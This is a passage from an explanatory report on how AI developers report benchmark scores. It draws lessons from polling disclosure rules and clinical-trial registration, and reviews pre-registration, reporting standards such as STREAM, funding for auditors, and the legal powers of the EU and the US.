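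The cost per test varies widely. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI. A multiple-choice test costs a small fraction of that. Thirty tests at $200,000 each would cost $6 million per developer, but an auditor can save money by selecting expensive tests less often and giving their results more weight. If cheap tests have a 1 in 2 chance of selection and expensive ones 1 in 10, counting each cheap result twice and each expensive result ten times keeps the average unbiased, but makes it noisier because it depends heavily on a few expensive tests.

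### What disclosure rules have achieved in polling

The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires member firms to post their sampling method, weighting and full tables online within two working days of a poll's publication, or to supply them on request. For polls of voting intention, firms must also state any change in method since their previous one. A similar rule for AI would require developers to flag comparisons like OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra and its predecessor used different harnesses.

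The Council also has a rule against cherry-picking. A client can keep a whole poll private, but if it publishes some of the findings, the polling firm must release any others that cast doubt on them. An AI company under this rule could still say nothing about its model's coding ability. But if it advertised one good coding score, it would have to publish any bad ones from the same set of tests.

This system costs very little. In its 2024 minutes, the British Polling Council reported spending about £4,300. Complaints are rare, which may mean that firms comply or that few people check. The Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) record only one upheld complaint, about data that a firm posted late. In an earlier case, a minister quoted one finding from a government survey, and the department released the related questions after the Council wrote to it.

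When the Council's officers proposed in January 2025 to apply the rule against cherry-picking to all polls, members objected to the rule itself. One argued that it could discourage clients from testing political messages, while another warned of clients "lying by omission". The officers agreed to write a new draft. AI companies would probably object to such a rule too, since it would hurt them most when their results were mixed.

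Disclosure is weaker in the United States. The American Association for Public Opinion Research runs a voluntary Transparency Initiative, whose members must report details such as sample sizes and whether their margin of error accounts for weighting (AAPOR 2023). Nonmembers have no such obligation, and according to Prospect, some sell their detailed results or don't release them at all.

In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) could not separate the effect of the polling firm from the effect of its methods, because some firms had disclosed too little. Separating a developer's house effect from the effect of its harness is the same problem. The task force also found that Republican-affiliated pollsters were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, though not in 2022. It suggested that these pollsters may tend to release results that favour Republicans,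 which would make them look accurate whenever other polls lean Democratic. Better disclosure of methods would not settle whether they do, because it doesn't reveal unpublished polls.

*What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024), by the forecasting site 538, found that pollsters were more accurate if they belonged to the Transparency Initiative or shared data with an academic archive. Their advantage over other firms was more than 3.5 points in 2000 but had shrunk to about 1.8 points by 2022. However, 538 grouped the firms by their status in December 2023, which is unlikely to have caused their accuracy in 2000. More likely, accurate firms are more willing to disclose their methods and data.

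A pollster's openness can be a useful signal even if it doesn't improve the polls. Silver Bulletin's pollster ratings factor in membership of transparency bodies, so members' polls get more weight. An AI aggregator could set its priors in a similar way. For example, it could assume that scores are inflated by 1 point if the developer discloses its settings and by 5 points if it doesn't, which would give developers a reason to disclose.

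### The record of clinical-trial registration

Drug regulation goes further than polling, because sponsors have to register many trials in advance and report the results even when they are bad. In the United States, results are normally due within a year of the trial's end. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials very likely subject to this rule had no results in the public register. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

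That is a poor record for a legal requirement, but the register at least makes it possible to count the missing results. If a register of AI tests were missing the same share of results, the worst-case range for the average would be about 30 points wide, compared with 77 for the table that BenchPress uses.

Weak enforcement is one likely reason for the gaps. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day but has not done so in the last five years. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its early warnings to offenders but refused a campaign group's request to impose fines.

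The same group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, also tried public pressure. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that average compliance among 39 sponsors rose by 2.17% in about three months. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this small rise came from the campaign.

If an AI company withholds a benchmark score, an auditor with access to the model can run the test and publish the result. This would give AI regulators a large advantage over the FDA, because nobody can quickly repeat a drug trial when a company withholds its results.

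### Registering AI tests in advance

Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a registration procedure for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators would set their goals, design the tests and write a plan, then register all three before running any tests. They could change the plan later if they documented and justified the changes. The researchers argue that current system cards include very little information about why a company chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others.

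Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't run a large trial quickly and in secret, but an AI company could run 100 benchmarks privately and then register the 40 with the best scores. Registration would be more convincing if the company had to submit its list before training ended, or if someone else chose the benchmarks.

A fixed list also gives developers a target to train for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning about companies that test their own products. An auditor could keep some fixed tests for comparing models over time and draw others at random from a larger pool. If a developer's models did much better on the fixed tests than on the random ones, after adjusting for difficulty, the developer probably trained for the fixed tests.

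Random checks of published scores can also discourage cheating. Suppose 4 of a company's 40 published scores came from an undisclosed setup. An auditor who rechecked 10 of the 40 at random would pick at least one of the four about 70% of the time.

Keeping the questions private would make it harder to train for the tests, but each audit may reveal some questions to the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers and each audit uses a random tenth of the question pool, about 41% of the pool will have passed through those servers after five audits. ARC Prize refused to run its private tests on Claude Fable 5 for a related reason.

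In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme that tests models on hidden data in a secure environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis in three fields, so it doesn't yet cover most of the benchmarks in launch posts.

### Current reporting standards

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the methods testers used to get the best performance from the model. They also report whether they stated in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

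In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM's 23 criteria to spring 2025 reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three authors had worked on STREAM. Together, the reports met 16 of the criteria at least partly. For any single test, however, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of the 23, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of the 19 that applied. None of the reports fully described how the testers had elicited the model's best performance, which is the information needed to estimate setup effects.

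One example shows how much a missing explanation can matter. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test where models chose a single answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder format in which models had to identify every correct answer. It measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, a 9-point difference that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI did not necessarily choose the easier format because it was favourable.

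*Evaluation Cards* covers all kinds of benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues designed its records to link each score to the exact part of the benchmark, the scoring rule, the organisation that ran the test and settings such as temperature and prompt template. Software fills in the records from existing databases, because people rarely complete extra forms. But software can't recover undisclosed information, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting. Although the records show which settings are missing, they can't reveal unreported tests because they leave plans made before testing to separate registration systems.

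Government guidance is voluntary too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It asks outside evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The same records from developers would show how many setups they had tried, and so how much of a high score might be luck. But the guide leaves the details of agentic tests, where harnesses matter most, to other documents.

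### Who would run the tests, and who would pay

One proposal is for nonprofit organisations to run all the benchmarks that appear in launch posts, with money from AI companies, governments and donors. Companies would submit a model at least a week before release. The testers would use a standard setup, plus the company's own if the company wanted, and publish all the results at launch. Each company would still choose which benchmarks to request, so selective reporting could continue unless the testers added others of their own choosing.

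Shared funding would make the testers less dependent on any one company. If five companies paid equal shares, losing one would cost a tester a fifth of that income, whereas an auditor with a single client could lose all its income after an unfavorable report. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections for safety and security audits, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and waiting periods before staff move between companies and auditors. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company selected.

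Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence for its November assessment. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence.

Auditors also need the version of the model that fits what they are measuring. Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond differed by 37 points depending on how the tester treated refusals, so an audit of capability would need access without safeguards, while an audit of what customers get would need the public version. The auditor should repeat a few tests after launch to check that the company released the model it had submitted.

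### Legal powers in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has had the strongest formal powers since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as TNW reported that month. The Commission could therefore produce independent scores even for models from a company that refused to cooperate with private testers. But these powers are meant for enforcing the law, so it may never publish the scores.

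Regulation can also change the direction of a house effect. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models the EU AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. These models carry extra obligations, so a company might want a high score in its launch post and a low one in its submission to the regulator. An aggregator would need to estimate a separate house effect for each kind of document.

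In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That could allow time for dozens of reruns, including of tests the developer had not chosen to publish. But in November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials could use the test results in their own decisions, but outside aggregators can use them only if the government or the companies publish them.
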